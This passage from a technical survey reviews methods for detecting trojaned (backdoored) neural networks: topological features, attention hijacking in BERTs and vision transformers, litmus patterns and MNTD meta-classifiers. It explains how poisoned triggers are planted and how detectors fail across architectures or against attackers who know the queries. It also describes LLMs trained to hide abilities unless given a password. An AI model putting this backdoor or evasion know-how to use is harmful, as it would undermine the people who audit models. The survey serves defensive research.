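However, the size of the effect varies greatly and bears little relation to how well the backdoor works. WaNet has a success rate of 98.6%, but its networks barely differ in topology from cleanly trained ones. A t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.09, not significant at the 5% level. This fits the shortcut hypothesis in one respect, because a warp spread over the whole image has no small local pattern for a few early neurons to detect. A detector trained on patch triggers could therefore easily miss a warping attack, even on an architecture it was trained on.

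Dolatabadi and colleagues also found similar signs in networks without a backdoor. They use "shortcut" more broadly than Zheng and colleagues, for any easy cue that a network learns in place of the intended task, such as the grass that cows stand on when the task is to recognise cows. In one test of bias, they trained ordinary networks to predict ten attributes, such as blonde hair, from celebrity photographs, and compared them with networks trained by a method that reduces reliance on gender. The ordinary networks had more persistent loops for all ten attributes. For blonde hair, the average was 0.138 in the ordinary networks and 0.088 in the others.

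The ordinary networks count as clean, so long-lived loops may indicate reliance on any easy cue, including a trigger. A detector based on these loops could raise false alarms on biased but untampered models, which are presumably far more common than trojaned ones. Its training set would need to include biased models among the clean examples.

Another experiment, on "unlearnable" data, is directly relevant to transfer between architectures. Unlearnable images contain tiny added perturbations that stop a network from learning anything useful from them. People can alter their photographs this way before posting them, to discourage others from training on them. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared networks trained on six types of unlearnable data with networks trained on clean data, averaging the persistence of all loops in each network. In ResNet-18, all six types raised the average, from 0.022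 to between 0.028 and 0.044. In DenseNet-121, four lowered it, from 0.027 to between 0.024 and 0.025, and the other two raised it only to 0.029 and 0.030.

The same change to the training data shifted the same feature in opposite directions in two architectures. The clean networks also differed between architectures. A threshold of 0.025, about midway between clean ResNets and the nearest altered group, would flag roughly three quarters of the clean DenseNets. A topological feature can therefore be informative within each architecture and still cause errors when a classifier is moved from one to the other. The result does not show that trojan signatures reverse in the same way, because these networks were not trojaned and the backdoor experiments used only ResNet-18.

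### Attention in trojaned transformers

Researchers can also look for a trigger's influence in the attention weights of transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that determine how much every token draws on every other token. With n tokens, these weights form an n×n matrix A in which each row sums to 1.

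Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, studied these weights in BERT, a transformer that reads text. The work shares two authors with the topological detector but does not use persistent homology. It counts how often one token attracts most of a head's attention. A head focuses on token t if

(1/n) · (number of rows i in which Aᵢₜ is the largest entry) > α

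where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. In a trojaned model, a head that normally focuses on an informative word such as "brilliant" often switches to the trigger once the trigger is in the sentence. In models that classify film reviews from the IMDB website, 79% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones had at least one head that switched away from an emotionally loaded word. For heads that normally focus on punctuation and other separators, the figures were 86% and 1%.

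AttenTD, the detector built on this pattern, searches for possible triggers without being given the real one. It inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time into 80 test sentences and keeps those that flip at least 90% of the predictions. It also combines promising words into phrases. If any candidate draws a head's attention, AttenTD classifies the model as trojaned. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on four collections of reviews. However, the real triggers also came from a published list of neutral words, so the search probably included many of them, which makes the task easier than finding an arbitrary phrase.

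Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, extended the idea to vision transformers (ViTs), which treat patches of an image as tokens. They searched 2,500 BERTs and ViTs for attention heads in which the trigger received most of the attention. Such heads appeared in 75% to 99% of the trojaned models, depending on the dataset. They also appeared in 3% to 18% of the clean models on four datasets, and in 64% of the clean ViTs trained on MNIST.

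That last figure would make the attention pattern a poor detector by itself. Their detector still reached an AUC of 0.97 on the MNIST ViTs, and between 0.94 and 0.99 across all five datasets, most likely because it examines attention only for candidate triggers that already send at least 80% of test images to the same wrong label. If so, much of its performance comes from the search for working triggers. Trojaned ViTs also had more hijacked heads than clean ones, with an average of about 22 of 96 compared with 2.

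This work tested whether the suspicious parts of the network matter to the backdoor, which the topological study did not. When Lyu and colleagues disabled the hijacked heads in ViTs, the attack success rate fell by 55 points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by less than 5 points. In BERTs, the attack success rate fell by about 27 points, but clean accuracy also fell by about 20, so much of the drop in attack success may have come from general damage to the model. The ViT result is good evidence that a trigger can act through a small set of identifiable components, but it does not establish that the correlation shortcuts in convolutional networks play the same role.

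Neither attention study tested a detector on an unseen base architecture. AttenTD reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 with three types of classifier, all built on the same BERT design. The work on hijacking covered both BERTs and ViTs, which makes the pattern more credible as a general one, but its main results do not include a detector trained on one and tested on the other. The method also has no direct equivalent for networks without attention heads, such as ResNets.

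### Following inputs through the layers

Other recent work applies topological ideas to the inputs of a single model. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) sorts a set of samples at each layer by their distance from the input, and records the rank of the nearest sample from the class the model finally predicts. A clean image of a 0 should have other 0s nearby at every layer, so its ranks should stay close to 1. If a trigger makes the model classify a 9 as a 0, many 9s should be closer to it than any 0 in the early layers, and the rank should drop to 1 only in later layers.

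*TED++* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which triggered inputs start near an ordinary class and move towards the attacker's target in deeper layers. This late move is compatible with a shortcut from early layers, because a few early neurons can respond to a trigger while the layer as a whole still places the image among others of its true class. However, TED and its extensions examine individual inputs and do not score the model before deployment.

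*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) also applies persistent homology to large language models. It represents each prompt as a point given by the model's internal activations at the last token. Its diagrams therefore describe how thousands of prompts are arranged, whereas the trojan detector's diagrams describe relations between neurons. Components that die late in the prompt diagrams indicate that prompts are far apart, and do not directly measure how strongly neurons are correlated.

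Most of their experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a retrieved document. In six models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the poisoned prompts were more spread out than clean ones and usually formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. A simple classifier using these features perfectly separated samples of 4,096 clean prompts from samples of 4,096 poisoned prompts, which is much easier than judging a single prompt.

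For their backdoor experiments, Fay and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, which served as the trigger. The password affected the two models differently, although the paper concludes that prompt injection and backdoors leave a consistent signature. In Llama 3, the password made loops appear earlier on average at all five layers they measured. In Mistral, it did so in the early layers but made loops appear later from the middle of the network onwards, with by far the largest shift at the last layer.

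Even a consistent result would not have provided a trojan detector. The experiment compares prompts with and without the password in a model already known to have a backdoor, but someone checking an unfamiliar model has no password to try. A test of detection would need a collection of clean and backdoored language models, with features computed from ordinary prompts. The conflicting results for Llama 3 and Mistral suggest that the collection should include several model families, because a rule learned from the late layers of one could give wrong answers in another.

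## Litmus patterns: test images that reveal a backdoor

A defender with only black-box access cannot use the topological detector, but can still choose which queries to send. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) optimises small sets of images on which clean and trojaned networks tend to give different outputs. A simple classifier then uses those outputs to label a suspect network as clean or trojaned. Checking a network takes at most ten queries and requires no clean or triggered images.

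### Optimising the images and the classifier together

A query to a network with K labels returns K numbers. Kolouri and colleagues use the logits, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. With M patterns z₁, …, z_M, the features of a network f are all its logits in one list:

F(f) = [f(z₁), f(z₂), …, f(z_M)]

The list has K × M entries. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 labels, so ten patterns give 43 × 10 = 430 numbers per network.

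The classifier g takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability that the network is trojaned. Given N training networks f₁, …, f_N with labels b₁, …, b_N (1 for trojaned, 0 for clean), training minimises

Σₙ L(g(F(fₙ)), bₙ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ)

over both the pixels of the patterns and the weights of the classifier. L is the cross-entropy, R penalises rough images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

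HRL Laboratories' *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, a patent on the method, describes the training loop:

1. Start with M images of random pixels and a random classifier.
2. Feed the images to the training networks and join each network's outputs into one list.
3. Classify each list and compare the result with the network's true label.
4. Adjust the classifier's weights and the images' pixels to reduce the error.
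5. Repeat until the images settle.

The training networks' weights stay fixed. Kolouri and colleagues also tried shortening the list to K numbers by taking the maximum or the average over the patterns for each label, but this worked no better and sometimes worse. According to the patent, shortening might help when there are many patterns.

The penalty R is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is lower for smooth areas than for speckle. A solid 4×4 white square on a black background has a total variation of 16, because its outline is 16 pixel edges long. The same 16 white pixels scattered so that none touch have a total variation of 64.

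Some constraint of this kind is sensible, because the images have far more adjustable values than there are networks to learn from. Ten patterns for CIFAR-10 contain 30,720 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours, ten images), and Kolouri and colleagues fitted them to 800 networks. Without a constraint, the optimisation could easily fit the patterns to peculiarities of those 800 networks.

They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons and is normally applied while a network is being trained. Here they applied it to already trained networks while optimising the patterns, so that the patterns had to work on many altered versions of each network. This was meant to make the patterns less sensitive to architecture, much as training on flipped and rotated photographs makes an image classifier less sensitive to orientation. But dropout only removes neurons from an existing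 network and cannot turn one type of architecture into another. The paper does not compare results with and without dropout, so its contribution is unknown.

### Results on unseen triggers

Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,800 networks on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10, 2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced collection of photographs with 200 labels) and 2,000 for each of two designs on GTSRB. They trojaned half of each group. Each backdoor made the network classify triggered images from one source class as one target class, and it worked on more than 90% of those images.

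The triggers were 20 hand-made patches, 7×7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5×5 for the other datasets. Ten of them appeared only in the training networks and the other ten only in the test networks, a division that the released code for *Universal Litmus Patterns* preserves. On GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the test networks also had new pairs of source and target class. (The 43 labels of GTSRB allow 1,806 such pairs, so a target label in the test set could still have occurred in training with a different source.)

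The table gives AUCs for one, five and ten images. The noise baseline uses the same kind of classifier but leaves the images as random pixels. VGG is an older type of image classifier that stacks its layers in sequence, without the added connections of a ResNet.

| Networks | Noise, M = 1 / 5 / 10 | Neural Cleanse baseline | Litmus patterns, M = 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
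| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.58 | not tested | 0.55 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.61 / 0.50 / 0.54 | not tested | 0.86 / 0.94 / 0.92 |

Five patterns did nearly as well as ten everywhere. A single pattern was much less reliable, and on the GTSRB ResNets it did little better than guessing. The high scores on unseen triggers show that the patterns had not merely adapted to individual training networks, despite the large number of adjustable pixels. However, the training and test networks in each row had the same architecture, so the patterns may still have adapted to that architecture.

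On MNIST, one image of random noise did as well as one optimised pattern. Almost any input could apparently reveal the differences between trojaned and clean digit networks, perhaps because the trojaned networks' training data contained half as many poisoned images as clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues lowered that ratio in steps from 50% to 1%, five litmus patterns still scored above 95%, but five noise images fell to almost 60%. Optimised patterns matter most when the backdoor is subtle or the task is harder than recognising digits.

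The method is also much faster than the Neural Cleanse baseline. Checking one GTSRB network took about 20 milliseconds on a graphics card, while Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes, roughly 90,000 times as long. On CIFAR-10 the times were 18 milliseconds and 4 minutes, and on MNIST 10 milliseconds and 3 minutes. These times don't include training the labelled networks, 1,000 for each GTSRB design.

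The Neural Cleanse baseline searches for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,806 searches on GTSRB. The original Neural Cleanse searches once per label, or 43 times. Searching by pairs suits backdoors that affect a single source class, but it makes the baseline slower. The baseline is also given the size of the trigger, which a real defender would not know.

### Transfer to other architectures and trigger sizes

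Kolouri and colleagues tested their patterns on architectures not used in training. They applied ten patterns optimised on a fixed GTSRB design, either VGG-like or ResNet-like, to two new groups of networks. One group contained 600 VGG-like networks with random depth and random numbers of convolutional filters and final-layer units. The other contained 400 ResNet-like networks with random depth and numbers of filters. Half the networks in each group were trojaned.

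The paper presents its results as ROC curves, which plot the share of trojaned networks caught against the share of clean networks wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The patterns still worked when the depth and width changed within an architecture family. The paper reports that they also generalised between VGG and ResNet, "albeit with some sensitivity loss", and recommends training on the type of architecture to be checked. Kolouri and colleagues are more cautious on their project page, where they describe transfer between VGG and ResNet as limited in both directions. Neither source gives an AUC (the area under the ROC curve) for this transfer, so it is hard to say how large the loss was.

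The set-up probably made transfer between families easier than it would be in practice. Both fixed designs began with the same kind of module, which learns to crop and straighten the image before the main network processes it. The task, the number of labels and the style of trigger were also the same. A defender who downloads an unfamiliar network can perhaps expect the task to match, but not the rest.

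Detection was clearly worse when the trigger size changed between training and testing. Five patterns optimised on GTSRB networks with 7×7 triggers reached an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns reached 0.88 on VGG-like networks and 0.96 on ResNet-like ones. This is a mild test of how well the method works on new triggers, because both triggers are small squares, although the 7×7 patch covers about twice the area of the 5×5 one.

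### Access to outputs does not make the method independent of architecture

Kolouri and colleagues argue that their approach is "agnostic to the network architecture" because it needs only a network's inputs and outputs. That is true of the procedure for checking a network, which runs on any classifier with the right input and output format.

The format is restrictive because the suspect network has to accept images of the same size as the patterns and return the same number of labels in the same order. If a supplier numbers the 43 traffic signs differently, the 430 outputs are in the wrong order, and the defender has to rearrange them before g can use them. A service that returns probabilities instead of logits is a smaller obstacle. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every label, so a defender could train g on log-probabilities from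 the start.

Whether the patterns still separate clean from trojaned networks is a separate matter, because they were fitted to particular networks. In each training step, the pixels of pattern zₘ move in the direction opposite to

Σₙ (pₙ − bₙ)·Jₙᵀwₘ + λ·∂R/∂zₘ

Here pₙ is the current probability that network n is trojaned, and wₘ contains the classifier's K weights for this pattern. The matrix Jₙ records how strongly each output of network n responds to each pixel of the pattern. It depends on that network's weights and architecture, so the finished pattern reflects the sensitivities of the training networks. Computing Jₙ requires white-box access only to the training networks, which the defender owns. An architecture with different sensitivities may respond weakly to the pattern, or respond for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

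The classifier g is also fitted to the training networks. Suppose g flags a network when the weighted sum of its logits exceeds 2, and a clean network has a sum of 1.2. Doubling the weights and biases of that network's last layer doubles all its logits. The network still picks the same label for every image and has no backdoor, but its sum is now 2.4, so g flags it. Architectures can differ in the typical size of their logits, which would cause the same kind of error.

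The description in HRL Laboratories' patent defines "transferable" patterns as ones that work on "similar, yet different" architectures, while the patent's first claim refers simply to different architectures. Later tests by Yang and colleagues favour the description's narrower wording. On GTSRB, litmus patterns had AUCs of only 0.32 to 0.60 on three unseen architectures.

### Why the patterns might work

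Kolouri and colleagues base their explanation on how convolutional networks recognise objects. These networks detect combinations of characteristic features and largely ignore where in the image they appear. Poisoned training makes the trigger a key feature of the target class. During optimisation, each pattern becomes a collection of many different triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to detect something in it that resembles its own trigger.

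This would explain the success on unseen triggers if small patches share enough parts, such as edges and corners, that fragments of the training triggers resemble the new ones. It would also help explain why five patterns do better than one, since five can hold a wider variety of fragments.

Some results fit this explanation less well. Random noise, which was not optimised to resemble anything, separated trojaned from clean MNIST networks with an AUC of up to 0.94. The backdoors also affected only one source class, so a trigger should not activate them without features of that class. The patterns may contain such features too, or the trigger may raise the target's logit a little even without them. A simple test would be to replace the optimised patterns with handmade collages of the ten training triggers. If the explanation is right, the collages should detect trojaned networks nearly as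 well. The paper does not report such a test.

### Later tests and a possible refinement

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) reran litmus patterns on the Tiny-ImageNet networks that Kolouri and colleagues had released. They got 96.5% accuracy, close to the original 95.8%, so the main result is reproducible on those networks.

Edraki and colleagues tested the method on their own collection of CIFAR-10 networks, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. Even with ten patterns, accuracy was only 68.6%. The share of trojaned networks caught averaged 52% but varied by 36 points either way, which suggests that the optimisation sometimes failed altogether. On Rounds 0, 1 and 2 of TrojAI, accuracy was 62.5%, 56.9% and 54.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. Round 2 is awkward for the method because its networks have between 5 and 25 labels, so their output lists differ in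 length.

Edraki and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the difficulty of finding patterns that work across architectures, since their collection mixes DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet18. Architecture may not be the only cause, because the collection also has 47 trigger shapes and several kinds of label change, including backdoors that send different classes to different targets. But Yang and colleagues found something similar with simpler backdoors when they trained litmus patterns on three architectures at once and tested them on new CIFAR-10 networks with the same architectures. The AUCs were 0.78, 0.55 and 0.57, far below the 1.00 that Kolouri and colleagues obtained with a single architecture. Adding architectures to the training set, the obvious remedy for poor transfer, can apparently weaken this detector even on the architectures included.

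Litmus patterns also did poorly in the TrojAI comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which evaluated each architecture separately but with shortened training. Mixed architectures therefore do not fully explain the poor results either.

Overfitting is another possible cause, and some evidence for it comes from outside backdoor detection. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, used optimised inputs to predict other properties of networks, such as their accuracy on new data. In one task, each network encoded a single picture of a garment, and the detector had to identify the type of garment. It was right 80.8% of the time with 128 directly optimised inputs and 85.6% of the time with 128 random inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, synthetic images of overlapping shapes did about as well as optimised inputs. This suggests that the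 pixel noise used by Kolouri and colleagues is a rather weak baseline. Random images with some structure would be a stricter test of how much the optimisation contributes.

To reduce overfitting, Kahana and colleagues produce every input with a shared generator, zₘ = G(uₘ), where uₘ is a short list of numbers specific to that input. The generator is a stack of linear layers, which are convolutional for images and so encourage local structure. Sharing G constrains the inputs more strongly than a total-variation penalty does, and it raised accuracy on the garment task to 87.7%. Litmus patterns could easily be generated the same way, but the experiments did not include trojaned networks, and reducing overfitting to individual networks would not necessarily improve transfer to a new architecture.

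## Meta-classifiers trained on shadow models

Litmus patterns require a collection of clean and trojaned networks, which a defender with a single suspect model does not have. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the method of Xu and colleagues, makes building that collection part of the procedure. It has three steps:

1. Train many networks on the suspect model's task, half of them clean and half trojaned with randomly chosen attacks. These are the shadow models.
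2. Optimise a set of queries together with a meta-classifier that uses the shadow models' answers to tell clean from trojaned.
3. Send the same queries to the suspect model and pass its answers to the meta-classifier.

The defender needs black-box access to the suspect model and a small clean dataset for the same task. In the main experiments, the attacker had half of the original training set and the defender had 2% (25,000 and 1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The shadow models were therefore much less accurate than the models under test, with 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 61%. The method only requires that a backdoor affect the shadow models in roughly the same way as it would a more accurate network.

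### Jumbo learning

The defender does not know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues draw a different one at random for each trojaned shadow model. They call this jumbo learning. Every attack has the form

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x), with new label y' = yₜ

This is the trigger formula given earlier, with t for the pattern and yₜ for the target label. Transparency has its own parameter α, the share of the original pixel that remains visible under the trigger, so the mask m is always 0 or 1.

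For image tasks, the defender draws five settings:

- **Mask.** With probability 20% the trigger covers the whole image. Otherwise it is a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels at a random position.
- **Pattern.** Each pixel value is random between 0 and 1.
- **Transparency.** For a trigger that covers the whole image, α lies between 0.8 and 0.95. For a square, α is 0 with probability 25% and otherwise lies between 0.5 and 0.8.
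- **Target label.** Every label is equally likely.
- **Poisoning rate.** The rate p lies between 5% and 50%.

On average, 20% of the trojaned shadow models thus have a faint overlay as their trigger, 20% an opaque patch and 60% a semi-transparent patch. The same formula works for other kinds of data. The mask selects a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in a sound recording and one to five hours in a record of electricity use. For text, the trigger is a random phrase of one or two words.

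Suppose a defender with 1,200 MNIST digits samples a 3×3 square near the top left corner, a transparency of 0.6, the target label 7 and a poisoning rate of 20%. The defender copies 240 of the digits and stamps the square on the copies. Where the pattern's value is 0.9, a black pixel (0) changes to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.36, and a white pixel (1) to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96. The defender labels all 240 copies 7 and adds them to the original digits, so the network trains on 1,440 images, a sixth of them poisoned.

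The finished network then outputs ten numbers for each of ten queries. Those 100 numbers, with the label b = 1, are one training example for the meta-classifier. Clean shadow models, which differ only in their random starting weights, provide the examples with b = 0.

### Query tuning

The meta-classifier g is a neural network with two layers. Its input F(f) is the list of a model's answers to all the queries, as with litmus patterns. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts both the queries and the weights of g to minimise the total classification error over the shadow models:

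Σᵢ L(g(F(fᵢ)), bᵢ)

Unlike the objective for litmus patterns, this one does not penalise rough images. With untuned queries, the AUC was up to 30 points lower. On MNIST, the tuned queries emphasised small local patterns, probably because most of the shadow models had small triggers.

Words cannot be adjusted by small amounts, so for text Xu and colleagues tune the vectors that a network uses to represent words. The defender has to feed these vectors directly into the suspect model, which requires access to its first layer, so MNTD is not strictly black-box for text.

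The queries and the meta-classifier also have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew both could train a trojaned network to pass the test. A randomised version of MNTD is meant to reduce this weakness.

### Training on clean models alone

Xu and colleagues also tested a one-class variant, which uses only clean shadow models and so involves no guesses about attacks. It learns a threshold ρ that clean models should reach, by minimising

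½·l₂(θ) + (1/ν)·(1/N)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − g(F(fᵢ))) − ρ

over the queries, the weights θ of the meta-classifier and ρ itself. N is the number of clean shadow models. The last term rewards a high threshold, while the middle term penalises every clean model that scores below it, more heavily when ν is small. The term l₂(θ) measures the size of the weights and prevents the meta-classifier from raising the threshold simply by scaling up all its scores. A suspect model that scores well below ρ does not resemble the clean ones.

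Without trojaned examples, training does not steer the queries towards inputs that reveal a backdoor. A query for which every network gives the same output, trojaned or not, satisfies this objective. On MNIST the one-class queries came to look like ordinary digits, on which a trojaned network is designed to behave normally. The variant may also flag a clean model that is unusual for a harmless reason, such as an unfamiliar architecture.

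### Detection results

The main experiments used images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), one-second spoken commands, electricity records from Irish homes and businesses, and film reviews. For each task, Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models, with ten queries. They tested it on 256 clean models and 256 trojaned models per attack. A modification attack replaces part of the input with the trigger, and a blending attack mixes a faint trigger into the whole input.

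The table gives AUCs. Besides Neural Cleanse, the comparison included Activation Clustering and Spectral Signature, which look for poisoned examples in the training data, and STRIP, which tests whether a prediction stays the same when the input is mixed with other inputs.

| Task and attack | MNTD, jumbo | MNTD, one-class | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, modification | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 (Neural Cleanse) |
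| MNIST, blending | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 (Neural Cleanse) |
| CIFAR-10, modification | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.88 (Spectral Signature) |
| CIFAR-10, blending | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 (STRIP) |
| Speech, modification | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Speech, blending | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Electricity, modification | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.57 (Spectral Signature) |
| Electricity, blending | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 (Activation Clustering) |
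| Film reviews, modification | 0.89 | 0.50 or less | 0.96 (Spectral Signature) |

Jumbo MNTD had the highest AUC on every task except film reviews. The one-class variant nearly matched it on electricity records but was no better than guessing on two other tasks. Xu and colleagues leave the question of why its performance varied to future work.

Neural Cleanse is the only one of the four competitors designed to evaluate whole models, and it cannot handle the two tasks with only two labels. The other three were designed to find poisoned examples or triggered inputs. Activation Clustering produces a score for a whole dataset, which Xu and colleagues used as the model's score. For Spectral Signature and STRIP, they averaged the scores of individual training examples, and they acknowledge that a direct comparison with these two is unfair. However, all three methods could use the attacker's training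 data, which is unavailable to MNTD.

The high AUCs also depend on how closely the shadow models match the models under test. Both had the same architecture, and the attacker drew triggers from nearly the same ranges as the defender, although no exact setting occurred in both groups. The networks were also small, and their CIFAR-10 accuracy of 61% is far below the 92% or more that an ordinary ResNet18 reaches.

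### Attacks outside the jumbo distribution

Xu and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks separately. MNTD detected the large trigger shapes very well on MNIST but somewhat less well on CIFAR-10, where the AUC ranged from 0.89 for an apple shape to 0.98 for a diagonal stripe. Triggers in several separate pieces gave AUCs of 0.93 to 1.00 across all five datasets. One altered a single pixel in each corner of an image, and another put "yes" at the start of a review and "oh" at the end.

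Each shadow model had a single target label, but MNTD also detected all-to-all backdoors, with AUCs of 1.00 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on electricity records. The all-to-all attack rarely worked on speech and film reviews, so there was little to detect.

Two further attacks do not poison the original training data. In a parameter attack, the attacker takes a finished network, computes a trigger suited to it and retrains it on inputs reconstructed from the network. MNTD detected this attack with an AUC of 1.00 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until a user adapts the network to a new task. Applied after this adaptation, MNTD reached AUCs of 0.99 and 0.93.

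These results are good evidence that the meta-classifier does not depend on one trigger shape or one way of planting a backdoor. But every trigger in the tests was a fixed pattern in a fixed place, so the formula for x' could still describe it. The tests included no warping attacks or triggers that change from image to image. Xu and colleagues suggest adding new types of trojan to the jumbo distribution as they become known, which helps only against attacks the defender already knows about.

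### Different architectures and training data

To test the meta-classifier on unseen architectures, Xu and colleagues used dog-and-cat networks of six designs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet. They left out one design at a time and trained the meta-classifier on 32 clean and 32 trojaned shadow models of each of the other five. They give the total as 640 shadow models, but these numbers add up to 320. The defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, because these networks are harder to train.

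The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and showed no benefit from training on a similar architecture. ResNet-18 scored 0.81 even though the training set included ResNet-50, while MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet, which had no similar architecture in the training set, scored 0.88 and 0.86. However, with only 32 test models per architecture, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.07, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

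The experiment also did not include a comparison run with a meta-classifier trained on the tested architecture, so it is unclear how much the change of architecture reduced accuracy. The trojaned test models came from the jumbo distribution, so the experiment tested transfer to a new architecture but not to new kinds of attack.

In another experiment, the defender had no data from the original source. Shadow models trained on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, still gave AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on MNIST models. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues substituted ten roughly matching classes from Tiny-ImageNet, such as rockets for aeroplanes and camels for horses. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for modification attacks but only from 0.95 to 0.94 for blending attacks. A rough substitute for the original data seems good enough for many purposes, at least when the architecture stays the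 same.

### Much weaker results in later tests

Other groups have had less success with MNTD. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared it with other backdoor detectors. For each dataset, they trained 512 clean and 512 jumbo shadow models with the same architecture and data as the suspect models, then tested the resulting detector on 200 clean models and 200 trojaned ones per attack. The table shows the share of trojaned models that MNTD caught and the share of clean models it wrongly flagged. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

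| Suspect models | Patch: caught / wrongly flagged | Blended: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 62% / 38% | 49% / 50% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 41% / 59% | 43% / 56% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 68% / 28% | 75% / 24% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 73% / 27% | 72% / 28% |

The two shares add up to nearly 100% in every case, as they would if the threshold flagged about half of all models. The threshold may therefore explain the many false alarms, but it cannot explain why MNTD caught so few trojaned models, because a detector with an AUC close to 1 would catch almost all of them at that threshold.

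The smaller number of shadow models is also an unlikely cause, since Xu and colleagues got good results with a quarter as many. The result on MNIST was also poor, so the difficulty of judging larger networks may not explain the problem. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, measured an AUC of 0.98 on simple traffic-sign networks of a familiar design. MNTD's performance evidently depends heavily on the set-up or the implementation, even when the architecture stays the same.

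*TrojanDec* (2025) applies MNTD to encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features for use in other tasks. MNTD's detection accuracy on trojaned encoders was between 51% and 56%. Encoders are quite different from the classifiers MNTD was designed for, so this is stronger evidence of its limited range than of a problem with its original results. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes MNTD and litmus patterns as effective against known attacks but unable to generalise to new ones. This assessment is harsher than the original tests of either method would suggest.

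### How MNTD differs from litmus patterns

MNTD and litmus patterns both jointly optimize up to ten queries and a classifier that takes the model's outputs as input. Kolouri and colleagues trained and trojaned their own networks for litmus patterns, as Xu and colleagues did for MNTD, so Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that MNTD uses simulated shadow models and litmus patterns use real-world ones. The litmus-pattern method starts from a labelled collection of models, whereas Xu and colleagues worked out how a defender with little data could produce one.

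The attacks in the two collections differ more. Kolouri and colleagues used a small set of handmade patches, and each of their backdoors affected one source class. MNTD's jumbo learning varies the trigger's size, position, colours and transparency as well as the poisoning rate, and each backdoor affects every class. Kolouri and colleagues also worked only with images, while MNTD's tests covered speech, electricity records and text.

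### Later detectors that need fewer shadow models

The main practical obstacle is the time it takes to train the shadow models. MNTD needed 14 hours on MNIST, where the networks were very small. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Prompting the Unseen*, 2024) took 4.8 hours to train a detector with 20 ResNet18 shadow models on one graphics card. At that rate, 4,096 shadow models would take about 41 days.

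Their detector, BPROM, works with so few because it first gives every model a new task. The defender surrounds images from an unrelated dataset with a border of adjustable pixels and tunes the border until the model classifies those images as accurately as possible. According to Huang and colleagues, this is harder with a trojaned model because the attacker's target class is adjacent to all the other classes in the model's internal representation. The meta-classifier, a set of 10,000 decision trees, then takes the model's outputs for a sample of the bordered images as input.

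Training on just ten clean and ten trojaned shadow models gave an average AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB over eight attacks, even though all the trojaned shadow models had the same type of backdoor. Each figure is based on 30 clean and 30 trojaned suspect models. When the shadow models were ResNet18s and the suspect models were MobileNetV2s, the AUC was still 1.00 on the three attacks tested.

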